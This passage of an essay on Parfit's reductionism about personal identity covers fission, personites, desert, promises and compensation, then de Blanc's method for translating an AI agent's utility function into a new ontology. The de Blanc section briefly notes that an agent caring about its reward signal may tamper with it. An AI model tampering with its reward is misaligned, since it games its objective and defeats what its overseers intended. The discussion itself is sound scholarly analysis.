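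Another complaint is that the argument is circular. Parfit (1993) discusses a version that David Lewis attributed to him, which starts from the premise that relation R is what matters and adds that R, unlike identity, can hold between one person and two others. Anthony Brueckner objected that Parfit has to show that R is what matters, not assume it. The six-step version avoids this problem by starting from the judgement that a man who keeps half of his brain keeps what matters. The question is then what he would lose if the other half also survived.

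### Were there two people all along?

The fifth step is that Parfit is neither Lefty nor Righty. If he had a soul, it might wake up in one of the two bodies, but nobody could discover which, and both men would be equally convinced that they had it. We could instead say that he survives as one person with two bodies and a divided mind, but Parfit thinks this distorts the concept of a person too much. If the two men lived on opposite sides of the world, forgot each other and met years later for a game of tennis, we would have to say that one person was playing against himself. We could also say that the two men are different people who together make up a third, Parfit. But if they fought a duel and one died, it would be hard to say how many people were left.

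Lewis's proposal is more attractive. He thought of a person as a series of stages spread out in time, much as a road is spread out in space. Two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Similarly, Lefty and Righty were two people all along, who shared a body and all their thoughts until the operation, and both survive it. On this view identity and relation R coincide even when a brain divides, so we don't have to choose which of them matters.

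Parfit calls the proposal "both elegant and ingenious" but denies that it solves the problem. One difficulty is that the number of people in the bed before the operation depends on what the surgeons do afterwards. Another appears if Lefty dies an hour after waking up and Righty lives for forty years. The man in the bed is a stage of Lefty, and he is as closely connected with Righty's later memories and plans as anyone could be. If relation R is what matters, Lefty has a reason before the operation to look forward to forty years that someone else will live. Lewis replied that before the operation neither man can wish for anything for himself alone, because they share every thought. The most either can wish is that at least one of them survives, which seems very close to the attitude Parfit recommends.

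The ORB describes another difficulty, which Johnston calls the personite problem. If people consist of stages, there also seem to be beings, which Johnston calls personites, that consist of only some of those stages. One of them has been exactly like the hospital patient since her birth but will cease to exist tonight. Johnston thinks it would be arbitrary to say that people matter morally and personites don't. But if personites matter too, then when the patient has her wrist reset, she hurts a being who will never use the healed hand, without asking its permission or compensating it. Johnston concludes that something is wrong with the naturalistic view of human beings that leads to this result. He concedes that the problem doesn't arise for a hedonistic utilitarian, who cares only about the balance of pleasure and pain, but he finds that view repellent.

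Johnston has also come to doubt the fifth step. *Review of Mark Johnston, Surviving Death* reports that he now thinks a person might survive as both of the resulting people. But this is part of a theory on which very good people literally live on in the rest of humanity, so anyone who adopts it to save the importance of identity must change their idea of identity at least as much as Parfit does.

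### The argument from below

Parfit has a second argument, which he thinks applies directly to ordinary life. Personal identity just consists in other facts, about bodies, brains and psychological connections. If one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter. So identity can't matter in itself.

For example, suppose all of a woman's brain cells have a defect that will eventually kill her, and surgeons can replace them with healthy copies. They could do this in a hundred operations, replacing a hundredth of her brain each time, or they could remove the whole brain first and then insert all the copies. Many people who think that a person lasts as long as her brain would say that she survives the first procedure, as a ship survives when carpenters replace its planks one by one, and that the second kills her. But the woman who wakes up has the same new cells in the same places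 either way. The procedures differ only in the order in which the surgeons remove the old cells and insert the new ones. Parfit thinks this order doesn't matter in itself, so it can't matter that one procedure preserves her identity and the other doesn't.

Johnston calls Parfit's argument an argument from below, because it starts from whether lower-level facts matter. He replies with an argument from above, that a person's survival matters, so the facts that make it up matter too, even if none of them would matter by itself. He adds that, if physicalism is true, every fact consists in facts about particles. No movement of a particle matters in itself, so by Parfit's reasoning nothing matters. Johnston treats this as a refutation of Parfit's principle.

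Parfit answers that he has a closer relation in mind than the one between particles and people. Knowing where every particle in the hospital is, and what "pain" means, isn't enough to work out who is in pain. But someone who knew all the facts about a person's bodily and psychological continuity, and what "person" means, could work out whether she had survived, if there was an answer. Someone who knew all this would learn only how to use a word from being told that she survived. In Parfit's example, a man always feels seasick when he crosses the English Channel. If he wonders whether the sensation counts as pain, he is asking about the word, and the answer gives him no further reason to stay at home.

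This answers the charge of nihilism, but the principle still seems too strong. It doesn't matter in itself that two people spoke certain words in a register office, yet it matters a great deal that they are married. Parfit could say that what matters is what follows from the ceremony, such as the promises they have made and what they can now expect of each other. That is plausible for marriage, but for survival he has to say that memories, plans and affections matter while the identity they normally make up does not. This won't convince someone who thinks these things matter because they are part of one person's life. The division case is the better argument because it removes identity and leaves everything else in place.

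Johnston makes a broader reply, which he calls minimalism. Cogito describes it as the view that metaphysics is always irrelevant to our practical concerns. On this view, the patient's concern about her hand never rested on a belief in a soul or any other further fact, so learning that no such fact exists gives her no reason to abandon it. She wanted to be able to use her hand in spring long before she had a theory of what would make her the same woman. Frankish similarly defends our concern about pain by saying that we objected to the state before we had a theory of it.

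Parfit thinks people do mistakenly believe, even if they have never put it into words, that there must always be an answer to whether someone in the future will be them. He attacked this belief with the combined spectrum, and he suspects that it lies behind people's concern for their own future. He compares this concern with blame. If you think criminals deserve to suffer because they acted freely, and then conclude that nobody acts freely in that sense, you have lost your justification, though you may stay angry. It isn't obvious which comparison is better. People could easily have both the mistaken belief and the concern without basing the concern on the belief.

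### The extreme claim and the moderate claim

If Parfit is right that identity isn't what matters, relation R might still give us a reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. Parfit calls this the moderate claim. The extreme claim is that if reductionism is true, we have no such reason. Joseph Butler said something like this about Locke's theory. Richard Swinburne, who believes in a further fact, thinks that without one we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die. John Perry, a reductionist, thinks that I have no more reason to prevent my own future pain than a stranger's, unless mine would interfere with my present projects.

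Parfit had earlier tried to refute the extreme claim by comparing the further fact to the sun and the psychological connections to the moon in daytime. When we stop believing in the further fact, the sun sets, and the moon may be the brightest thing in the sky. In *Reasons and Persons* he admits that this doesn't answer Swinburne, because a bright moon doesn't turn night into day. If only the further fact ever gave us a reason to care about our future, the psychological connections don't start giving us one when we stop believing in that fact.

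Parfit's claim about teletransportation has the same ambiguity. He thinks that someone whose copy wakes up on Mars has everything that matters in ordinary survival. This sounds reassuring, but he points out that it equally supports the conclusion that ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and copied.

One argument for the moderate claim is that we have reason to be specially concerned about our children although we are not identical to them, so a relation other than identity could also justify special concern about our future selves. Parfit rejects this argument too. A defender of the extreme claim will ask why you should care now about the later lives of people you love, and saying that you will still love them then doesn't answer the question. The two kinds of concern also differ, because you can't anticipate your daughter's pain as you anticipate your own, even if her operation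 upsets you more than yours does. Parfit thinks such anticipation may be justified only if there is a further fact. He concludes that both claims are defensible and that he has no argument that refutes either.

The extreme claim may be weaker than he allows. Its defenders say the patient should obviously worry if the woman in pain tomorrow will be her, but that this is not obvious if the woman will merely have her memories and character. Suppose that there are souls, and that tomorrow's woman will have the patient's soul but none of her memories, affections or plans. The only reason for the patient to be specially concerned about this woman seems to be that the woman will be the patient. If a defender of the further fact can accept that reason without further justification, a moderate can presumably do the same with relation R.

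By 1995 Parfit was more willing to say that we have reason to care about our futures, though perhaps less than we think. In Cogito, he distinguishes several sources of concern. One, which he takes from Perry, is that your future self will probably be best placed to carry out your present projects. An exact copy could finish your book equally well, so this gives you as much reason to care about the copy as about your own future. Another is that you may care about yourself as you care about a friend. Neither gives you the kind of concern that comes with anticipation, which is the kind he thinks reductionism might weaken or show to be groundless.

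In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit also defends a milder conclusion, that it can be rational to care less about your distant future than about your near future. You will probably have far fewer psychological connections with yourself in forty years than with yourself tomorrow. If connectedness is one of the things that justify your concern, you may care less when there is less of it, just as you may owe less to a slight acquaintance than to a close friend. People who say that prudence requires equal concern for every part of one's life object that a pain in forty years will be just as painful, and just as much yours, as a pain tomorrow. Parfit agrees that the passage of time alone is no reason to care less, but he thinks weaker connectedness can be.

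### Can an agent do without a future?

Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, answered Parfit in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989). She argues that people have to think of themselves as one person in order to act. The patient has many desires that pull in different directions and only one body to act with, so she has to settle on something to do. Almost anything she does also takes time. When she agrees to the operation, she is relying on someone to keep the plaster dry, do the exercises and use the hand. She can't see herself as carrying out a plan without identifying with the woman who will finish it. According to Korsgaard, this practical need justifies treating oneself as one person, whether or not a deep fact makes someone the same person over time.

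This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that reductionism makes planning irrational, but it less clearly supports the special importance of identity. Parfit points out that, before his brain divides, he could decide that Lefty will travel the world and Righty will stay at home. Each man would wake up with the intention Parfit formed for him and would probably carry it out, so Parfit would be acting through two future people, neither of whom is him.

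We sometimes have to plan for ourselves much as we plan for other people. Parfit used to take sleeping pills that left him awake for about an hour and wiped out his memory of the second half of it. If he decided during that half-hour how to solve a practical problem, he would wake up without the intention. He had to write to himself as he would to somebody else, and he once found such a letter under his razor. He was clearly one agent in Korsgaard's sense, but his plan worked because he had left himself the letter.

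Korsgaard's argument also seems to leave out some of what people care about. An old man who expects to spend his last week in pain, too ill to carry out any plan, still dreads that week. Her argument may explain why he should identify with the man who will finish his projects, but he will have no projects to finish that week. If his dread is reasonable, something other than the needs of action must justify it.

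In his interview with The ORB, Johnston also suggests that we may have to think of ourselves in a certain way for practical reasons. He thinks we can't discover our own nature by theory or experiment, and that when the evidence leaves an urgent practical question open, we may take whatever view allows us to go on living. Parfit would deny that the question is open, because he thinks we have good evidence against souls and that no other fact about identity remains to be discovered.

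### When belief in a lasting self weakens

Parfit's arguments seem to have changed him. He wrote that, while he believed in a further fact, his life had seemed like a glass tunnel through which he moved faster every year, with darkness at the end. When he stopped believing in it, the walls disappeared. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people, and his death seemed less bad to him. He could now describe it as the absence of later experiences connected in certain ways with his present ones.

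He admitted the effect was limited. He was still much more concerned about his own future than about a stranger's, and reviewing the arguments could only "stun" this concern for a while. He expected the same of other people, because animals without special concern for their own futures are more likely to die before they reproduce. He also thought others might find the view depressing.

Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns are a good test of whether people who deny a lasting self care less about their own future, because their tradition teaches that there is no such self. Nichols, Strohminger, Rai and Garfield (2018) compared Tibetan monastics with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. The monastics denied the continuity of the self more strongly than the other groups, but they were also the most afraid of death and the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that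 someone else could gain more time. The researchers had expected them to be less afraid and more generous.

This result counts against the idea that accepting the doctrine automatically removes fear. It doesn't show that the doctrine makes anyone more afraid, because people who worry about death may be more likely to enter a monastery, and life there may involve thinking about death more often. A monk may also sincerely accept the teaching without absorbing it fully enough to change his attitudes and emotions. In the interview with Cogito, Parfit describes absorbing it in this way as one of the main purposes of Buddhist meditation.

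Other researchers have found that beliefs about the self can change behaviour. Bartels and Urminsky led some people to expect to change a great deal, and these people became more likely to take a smaller reward soon than to wait for a larger one. Bartels, Kvaran and Nichols found that people who expected to change more, or whom the researchers had led to expect this, gave more to charity. Both findings fit Parfit's suggestion that people care less about their more distant futures when they expect fewer connections with them. The results on giving are also closer to his report about himself than the monastics' answers are.

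However, these experiments are about how much a person's values, beliefs and goals will change. Someone can expect to have very different values in ten years and still believe that the same soul will have had both sets. So the experiments test whether concern depends on connectedness, whereas the study of monastics comes closer to testing what happens when people deny a further fact. The sacrifices also differed, and it may be easier to give away money that a rather different person would have spent than to give up part of one's life.

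The monastics' fear gives Johnston some support. If people who deny that there is a lasting self still fear death, their fear may never have depended on believing in one. But Parfit can also explain the fear, as one that remains after its justification is gone. He compares his own remaining doubts to looking down from a window at the top of a skyscraper and being afraid even though he knows he is in no danger. On Johnston's account, the monastics' fear never needed that sort of justification. We can't tell from the questionnaires which of them is right.

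Evidence about motives can't settle what people have reason to do, because someone can have a reason without being moved by it. Parfit borrows an example from Korsgaard of a woman so depressed that she doesn't care about anything. She could still believe she has a reason to do something, because she will regret it later if she doesn't. Similarly, a student who takes the smaller reward after reading that she will change may be ignoring a good reason to wait. To find out whether she is, we would have to know how much her connections with her future self matter, but the experiment measured only how much she cared.

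## What happens to desert, compensation and fairness without persons?

How much a woman cares about her own old age is largely her own business, but other people also rely on her being the same person over time. A court that fines her for something she did last year assumes she is the person who did it. A friend who lent her money expects her, not her sister, to pay it back. Her parents thought it was fair to make her practise scales because she would be the one who could later play the piano.

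### Punishing an old crime

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit wrote that a reductionist could defend the claim that nobody deserves punishment, but could also defend denying it. Suppose people have souls, and when surgeons divide Parfit's brain between two people, Lefty and Righty, his soul goes with Righty. Lefty remembers Parfit's crimes and has his character, but he didn't exist when Parfit committed them, so it seems unfair to punish him. This suggests that psychological continuity can't pass on guilt without a further fact, such as having the same soul. If reductionists are right that there is no such fact, perhaps nobody is ever guilty of earlier crimes. Parfit compared this dispute to the one over whether people can deserve punishment if earlier causes made their crimes inevitable.

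Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, replies that the conclusion doesn't follow. Lefty is innocent because he isn't Parfit, so the example supports the claim that guilt requires identity, whatever identity consists in. An ordinary thief is identical to the man who stole the car even if reductionism is true. Someone who stops believing in souls changes her view of what makes a man the same person, and she can change her view of what makes him guilty at the same time. Adams also uses Parfit's comparison between persons and nations against him. Hardly anyone thinks a nation is something over and above its people, their territory and what they do together. Most of us still think nations can be guilty and can receive compensation, and even if we're wrong, it isn't because we believe nations have souls.

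Parfit could answer that whether Lefty is Parfit depends on whether the other transplant succeeded, and that this seems too trivial to settle guilt. Adams thinks it matters a great deal in law, because many rights and duties are hard to divide. If both transplants succeed, two men wake up claiming the same house instead of one.

Parfit also claims, more mildly, that people deserve less punishment when they have fewer psychological connections with themselves at the time of the crime. He imagines a man of ninety, a rightful holder of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit accepts that the crime is still as much his as ever, but thinks this is trivial, in the same way that all accomplices are equally accomplices although some did far less than others. He thinks the weakening of psychological connections over time partly explains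 why many countries set a time limit on prosecutions, though there are other good reasons, such as the loss of evidence.

If the man had spent the seventy years in a coma and woken with the same temper, people would probably be more willing to punish him. This fits Parfit's claim. But it also fits the view that the prizewinner deserved punishment all along and has since made up for what he did. That view requires him to be the same man who did it.

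### Promises to an earlier self

Normally, the person to whom you made a promise can release you from it. Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think that he has ceased to exist.

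In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might plausibly believe that her husband can't release her from her promise, because she made it to a young man who, in a sense, no longer exists.

In Adams's version of the story, the couple are arch-conservatives when young, and the wife promises to block any gift of land to the peasants. Years later both have become more liberal, and her husband asks her to sign the land away. He has changed as much as Parfit's Russian, but Adams thinks she has no obligation to refuse. Parfit might reply that an evil promise never bound her, or that she too has become a different self. To answer this, Adams has her make the same promise to her father-in-law instead, who has since died and left them the land. In that case she would feel some obligation, although the promise is just as bad and she has changed just as much.

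Adams concludes that the wife in Parfit's story is being loyal to ideals that gave meaning to the couple's life together. Readers may not share all his intuitions about these marriages, but those who do can explain why she refuses to sign without supposing that her husband has been replaced.

### Compensation and the separateness of persons

A woman may sensibly let a dentist drill her tooth today to avoid worse pain next month. Utilitarians think we should aim for the greatest total of benefits minus burdens, so they approve of a similar trade even when one person has the pain and another gets the benefit. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Philosophers call this distinction the separateness of persons.

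Parfit thinks critics of utilitarianism tend to confuse the claim that benefits to a stranger can't compensate you for a burden with the claim that they can't morally outweigh it. He accepts the first claim, but a utilitarian denies the second. For example, if engineers flood one farm to save ten others, the farmer gets nothing in return, but the engineers may still have done the right thing.

According to Parfit, reductionism bears on this dispute in two ways. The first concerns the scope of principles of fairness, or which cases they apply to. Suppose we could impose a hardship on a child, either for his own greater benefit as an adult or for a similar benefit to his younger brother. Most people think only the second could be unfair. But the child shares few memories, beliefs or aims with the adult he will become, and he may not care what happens to that adult. A reductionist may therefore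 think the first is somewhat unfair too. If so, principles of fairness apply within a life as well as between lives, and this takes us further from utilitarianism.

The second concerns the weight of these principles, meaning how much they count against a larger total. If they rest on the fact that we are different people, and this fact is less deep than we thought, Parfit thinks it is more plausible to give them less weight. He argues that to say two people are different is just to deny that they are the same person, so if identity is less deep, non-identity is too. This is his reply to the objection that reductionists weaken the unity of each life without bringing different lives any closer together.

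Thomas Nagel objected that a view about identity over time can only change the size of the units among which we distribute benefits. Parfit replied that new beliefs about the facts often make it plausible to weigh a principle differently, and that Nagel hadn't shown why this case should be an exception.

### Two children and three plans

The two changes can favour different choices. Suppose a trustee must choose one of three plans for two children, Ann and Ben. The table gives made-up figures for how well each fares in childhood and in adulthood.

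| Plan | Ann as a child | Ann as an adult | Ben as a child | Ben as an adult | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour Ann | 8 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Hard childhoods | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 | 22 |
| Steady lives | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Suppose the trustee scores each plan by the formula

score = T − wG,

where T is the total, G is the gap between the best-off and the worst-off unit, and w is the weight she gives to equality.

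1. If her units are whole lives and w is 1, the gaps are 12, 0 and 0, so the plans score 12, 22 and 20. She chooses hard childhoods.
2. If she widens the scope of equality so that each childhood and each adulthood is a unit, and keeps w at 1, the gaps are 8, 7 and 0. The scores are 16, 15 and 20, and she chooses steady lives.
3. If she goes back to whole lives but lowers w to 0.1, the scores are 22.8, 22 and 20. She chooses to favour Ann.

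If she makes both changes, she favours Ann if she lowers the weight w below one half, and chooses steady lives if it stays above that. She never chooses hard childhoods, though many parents choose something like them when they make their children practise scales.

A different measure of inequality could give different results, but the trustee still needs to know how much less equality should count, and Parfit doesn't tell her. He claims only that utilitarianism is more plausible than it would be if there were a further fact, and he leaves open how much more.

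### Compensation at a single moment

Parfit also considers a more extreme argument, that only the further fact could allow a later benefit to make up for an earlier burden. If there is no such fact, a benefit can compensate someone only for a burden felt at the same moment, as when a sublime view from a mountain makes up for the freezing wind on a climber's face. The trustee's units would then shrink from childhoods to moments, and a principle of equality would require her to relieve the worst experiences first, whoever has them. This is close to negative utilitarianism, the view that preventing suffering matters more than promoting happiness.

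Parfit doubts that equality between moments should count for as much as equality between lives did. If compensation over time is impossible, a month of pain for one patient is no worse in itself than a day of the same pain for each of thirty patients. The month would usually be harder to bear, because the patient would dread the days to come, but he would have no further complaint about having to suffer them all.

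Adams thinks Parfit's view of survival counts against the extreme argument. On that view, the existence of a future person who stands in relation R to you is about as good for you as surviving. If so, a benefit to that person could presumably compensate you for a burden now. Someone who also accepts the extreme claim about self-concern can escape this objection, but only by giving up the reassuring part of Parfit's view.

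### Can a shallow boundary matter?

Parfit compares the boundaries between lives to the borders between countries. He says that when we relieve suffering, we don't try to even out how much different nations have suffered over the centuries, so perhaps we shouldn't try to even it out between people either.

His comparison is reasonable for famine relief, but a border can matter a great deal without marking anything deep, as when it determines which government must repay a loan or who may vote. Punishment and promises seem more like the loan than the famine, because we want to know who is responsible for something that has already happened. So a reductionist could give the boundaries between people less weight in relieving pain without giving them less weight in deciding who owes what.

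Adams defends the boundaries by pointing to what people do with whole lives. He says he treats his own life as a project, which his parents began and he took over. This allows him to marry, take out a thirty-year mortgage and start scholarship that will take twenty years. He also cites Susan Wolf's point that if a mother cared about her son's future only as far as it was psychologically connected with the boy he is now, she would have little reason to make him unhappy now for the sake of the man he will become. Wolf adds that we care about persons because they can live interesting and admirable lives, and a short stretch of a person can't live a life.

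Adams doesn't claim that everyone has to live this way. He accepts that treating lives as projects might make no sense if people often divided or merged, but he sees no reason why our present concerns should suit such a world. His view is a good defence of the trustee who chooses hard childhoods. She can say that Ann the child and Ann the adult aren't rivals for her money, because the woman will use what the girl learned. The defence is weaker when a child dies young or when the hardship contributes nothing to her later life.

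Parfit didn't rest his later ethics on reductionism. Suikkanen notes that Parfit's book *On What Matters* never mentions personal identity and defends contractualist theories, which philosophers had usually taken to depend on the separateness of persons. Suikkanen argues that Parfit's versions don't depend on it.

### A good will in an impersonal world

Johnston had defended ordinary self-concern against Parfit, but in *Surviving Death* (2010) he goes further than Parfit by denying that there are persisting selves. He describes reality as wholly impersonal but thinks it still contains goodness. On his account, a person with a good will gives the legitimate interests of everyone, present and future, as much weight as her own.

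Baker (2015), in *Selfless Persons*, agrees with him that there are no selves but thinks he has assumed the first-person perspective he meant to do without. A person can count other people's interests as much as her own only if she can think of herself in the first person. Suppose a nurse has one dose of painkiller and both she and a patient have a headache. To be impartial, she has to know which headache is hers, if only to avoid favouring it. Baker concludes that a world containing a good will contains first-person perspectives too, so it isn't wholly impersonal.

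Baker seems right that impartiality requires a first-person perspective, but it is less clear that this makes the world less impersonal than Johnston says. The neurologist can report that the nurse thinks "this headache is mine" and explain what the thought does, just as an engineer can describe a robot whose map has a tag for itself. Baker thinks something would still be missing, because she holds that persons have first-person properties that can't be reduced to anything impersonal. If she is right, Johnston's impersonal world leaves out something his good person needs, though a reductionist will say the good person needs only the first-person thought.

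### Who else is in the dentist's chair?

If Lewis is right about stages, there seem to be shorter series of stages within a life, which Johnston calls personites. They pose a problem for fairness too. Eric Olson raised much the same problem in 2010 and called these beings subpersons.

Johnston and Olson raise a worse problem than the possible unfairness to Parfit's child. Parfit suggested treating distant parts of a life a little like different people, but they argue that, on views like Lewis's, each life contains a multitude of shorter-lived beings, called personites, with full claims of their own. One personite feels the dentist's drill and never gets the benefit. Another does a child's homework and never sees the exam results, which may be unfair to it. If you promise to meet a friend on the far side of a lake, you also seem to make promises to countless personites that will be gone before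 she gets there. And if a court sends a thief to prison, it also imprisons personites that began after the theft.

Johnston argues that we can't ignore personites, the shorter-lived, person-like parts of a person's life. Whether a being matters morally seems to depend on what it is like, not on what surrounds it. A man who lives for forty years and dies clearly matters. Suppose another man lives for eighty years, and his first forty years are exactly like the first man's life. The first half of his life is a personite exactly like the man who died, so it should matter just as much.

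Kowalczyk (2022), in *Johnston versus Johnston*, answers Johnston's argument with the example of a cat called Tibbles. A second cat, Tib, has no tail but is otherwise exactly like Tibbles. All of Tibbles except the tail is exactly like Tib, but nobody concludes that two cats are sitting where Tibbles is. So something can be exactly like a cat without being one, if it is part of a larger cat. Kowalczyk suggests that a personite can similarly be exactly like a person without having a person's moral status. This weakens Johnston's argument, but it doesn't explain why a personite that felt the drill would have no complaint. Someone who believes in personites might therefore add that they don't feel anything.

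Another answer is that there are no personites. Endurantists hold that a person is wholly present at every moment of her life and isn't made of stages. Johnston thinks they can't avoid personites if they also reject souls, because another community could have used a stricter concept of a person, on which people last for less time, without making any mistake. *Are Personites a Problem for Endurantists?* (2020) replies with the example of a professorship. A community could say, without making any mistake, that the Grote Professor in London is British now, was Canadian from 1988 to 1998, and didn't exist from 1982 to 1988. It wouldn't follow that a strange intermittent being shares the current professor's body and thinks his thoughts. This reply is persuasive because we can often introduce a new way of talking without adding anything to the world.

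People who do believe in stages have other options. Kaiserman, in *Stage Theory and the Personite Problem*, argues that Johnston's arguments work if a person is a whole series of stages but fail if she is a single stage. On the single-stage view, the woman in the chair will have a healthy tooth because a suitably related later stage will have one. Kowalczyk objects that the series still exist, and that we sometimes talk about them, as when we consider a life as a whole.

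The hedonist whom Johnston exempts from the problem can treat suffering like mass. A statue and its bronze each weigh ten kilos but don't weigh twenty together, and a toothache likewise counts once however many beings share it. Kowalczyk thinks people who accept personites can keep much more of ordinary morality than this. They can say that a benefit compensates for an earlier burden to the extent that the stage that enjoys the benefit stands in relation R to the stage that bore the burden, so going to the dentist is still as reasonable as before.

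Johnston objects that this principle is biased, because a person enjoys her own compensation while a personite has to accept compensation that goes to someone else. Kowalczyk replies that the principle sometimes favours personites. His example is a man who saves for a holiday throughout his twenties and has repeated amnesia and changes of character around the age of forty. He can take one month off at 35 or two months at 45. The principle may favour the shorter holiday, because at 35 he has more connections with the young man who earned it, even though waiting would give him more holiday over his whole life. The example answers the charge of bias, but it shows that Kowalczyk's principle can't preserve every ordinary judgement about prudence.

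*Worm-theoretic Persistence and Temporal Predication* accepts that a life contains more than one being that matters morally, but argues that we can keep ordinary ethics. Noonan (2025), in *The personite problem remains*, still thinks we must give up either such an abundant ontology or some central moral intuitions.

Kowalczyk is more worried about a question that would arise even without personites: why does it matter that a burden and its compensation fall within one person's life? A soul wouldn't answer it, since we could still ask why a benefit to the same soul should make up for an earlier pain. This also casts doubt on Parfit's extreme argument, which assumes that the further fact could justify compensation in a way that relation R can't. Kowalczyk finds a possible answer in Johnston's remark that persons feel a demand to live their lives and give them a shape. We seem to feel this demand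 about our whole lives and not about arbitrary parts of them. A reductionist can describe the feeling as well as anyone. But a baby feels no such demand, and most people would still think it fairer for the baby who had the painful injection to get the immunity.

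## How can a value be restated when its concepts are replaced?

Kowalczyk's rule about compensation takes a value that people state in terms of one person's life and restates it in terms of stages and the psychological links between them. Frankish did something similar for the badness of pain, and Parfit for the importance of survival. Each dealt with one value and had to argue with people who thought the new version left out what mattered. A general method for translating values into a new ontology might make some of these arguments unnecessary.

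### Ontological crises

The idea of an ontological crisis comes from work on artificial agents. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores how good each possible state of the world is. Programmers write the rule in terms of the agent's ontology, its model of what the world contains. If the agent later replaces that ontology with a more accurate one, the rule may no longer apply to anything, in which case the agent can't plan until it has a new one.

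His example is an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movements of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, it can predict more accurately what will happen in the region but no longer knows which outcomes to prefer.

Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal entirely in terms of the agent's perceptions, since the possible perceptions stay the same when its ontology changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. We build agents to change the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes, so an agent that cares about the signal may tamper with it. People's values are also mostly about the world. A woman who wants her daughter to be well would not be satisfied with forged letters saying that she is.

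He adds that humans also face ontological crises. Someone who thinks "this pain is bad for her" and then accepts a description of the world that contains only ions and cells is in the same position as the agent with the quantum ontology.

### De Blanc's method

Call the old ontology O₀, the new one O₁ and the old utility function U. De Blanc looks for a map, φ, that takes each state in the new ontology to a state in the old one. The agent can then give the new state s the value

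U(φ(s)).

The map from new states to old ones may be probabilistic. If it takes a new state to each of two old states with probability one half, the new state's value is the average of the two old states' values.

To find the right map, he treats each ontology as a machine with a finite number of hidden states. When the agent takes an action x, the machine moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the action and the current state and are listed in a table, Tˣ. The new state then produces a sensor reading, with probabilities listed in a second table, A. The actions and possible readings are the same in both ontologies because the agent still has the same body.

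A good map should depend only on how the two machines work, not on how their states are labeled. If the machines work identically, the map should match them state for state, and if they are nearly alike, it should come close to doing so. To measure this, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones. (He calls it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse.) The agent can then predict the result of an action either directly in the new ontology or by translating the current state into the old ontology, working out the result there, and translating that back. If the maps are good, the two predictions will be close. The same should hold when the agent starts from the old ontology and translates through the new one. The agent should also expect the same sensor readings from a state and its translation.

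He measures each mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q). This is zero if q gives everything the same probability as p does. It grows as q gives less probability to things that p makes likely, and it is infinite if q rules out something that p allows. For tables, he adds up the divergences of the columns. The agent chooses φ and ψ to make this total as small as possible, where Σₓ means a sum over all the actions:

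Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in the last two terms, which makes the tables the wrong size to multiply. This version follows the description he gives in words.)

He tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers there are five places. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found several solutions. The best one matched each new end with the corresponding old end, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth place with the old third. It divided the new middle place almost equally between the old second and third. Only the right-hand end has value after the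 translation, so the agent still goes there.

A more detailed goal also carries over. Suppose the agent had valued the four places at 0, 2, 6 and 10. The new middle place is then worth 0.503 × 2 + 0.496 × 6, or about 4, and the five places are worth 0, 2, 4, 6 and 10. This seems a sensible way to extend the old preferences to a longer corridor.

### A quiet patient

The method can go wrong when the state that matters has few outward signs. Suppose a nurse's old model of a patient has two states: pain, which she values at −10, and no pain, which she values at 0. She can wait or give morphine, and she hears either crying or nothing. In this model, patients cry exactly when they are in pain, waiting changes nothing, and morphine ends any pain. A neurologist then gives her a better model with three states.

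| New state | What she hears | If she waits | If she gives morphine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pain signals, and the patient can move | Crying | A | B |
| B: no pain signals | Nothing | B | B |
| C: pain signals, but the patient can't move | Nothing | C | B |

The best map takes A to pain and B to no pain. If it took C to pain, the old model would predict crying where the nurse hears nothing, and the divergence would be infinite. Giving C even a small chance of mapping to pain makes the fit worse. So the best map takes C to no pain. In the reverse direction, it takes "no pain" to B with probability 0.8 and to C with probability 0.2.

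These maps aren't perfect. The new model predicts B with certainty when the nurse gives morphine in any of the three states and when she waits in B. In each of these four cases, the detour gives B a probability of only 0.8, which adds −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, to the error. When she waits in C, the detour gives C a probability of 0.2, which adds about 1.61. The other predictions match exactly, so the total error is about 2.50, and no other maps give a lower total.

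The new values are therefore −10 for A and 0 for both B and C, and the nurse has no reason to give morphine to a patient in C. Most people would agree with her if C is a patient under a good anaesthetic. But C could also be a patient who is paralysed, wide awake and in agony. The table would be the same for both patients, and de Blanc's method uses only the table. A brain scanner might help the nurse tell them apart, but it would give her new kinds of sensor readings, and the method assumes that the kinds of readings she can get don't change.

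De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies. He leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use different lengths of time, or when their states are continuous.

The quiet patient illustrates a different limitation of the method. It finds the new state that behaves most like the old one, but two states can behave alike and differ in value. Someone who believes in non-physical feelings thinks this is true of a person in pain and her zombie duplicate. If the old ontology contains both, the method gives no reason to translate the neurologist's description as one rather than the other.

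### Three translations of survival

Even when we know exactly what will happen to someone, there can be several ways to translate a value. Suppose you believe that a person's survival is worth 1 and her death 0. You then adopt an ontology without persons, which describes only the degree of psychological continuity, from 0 to 1, between someone now and each of her successors. Here are three rules for translating your value.

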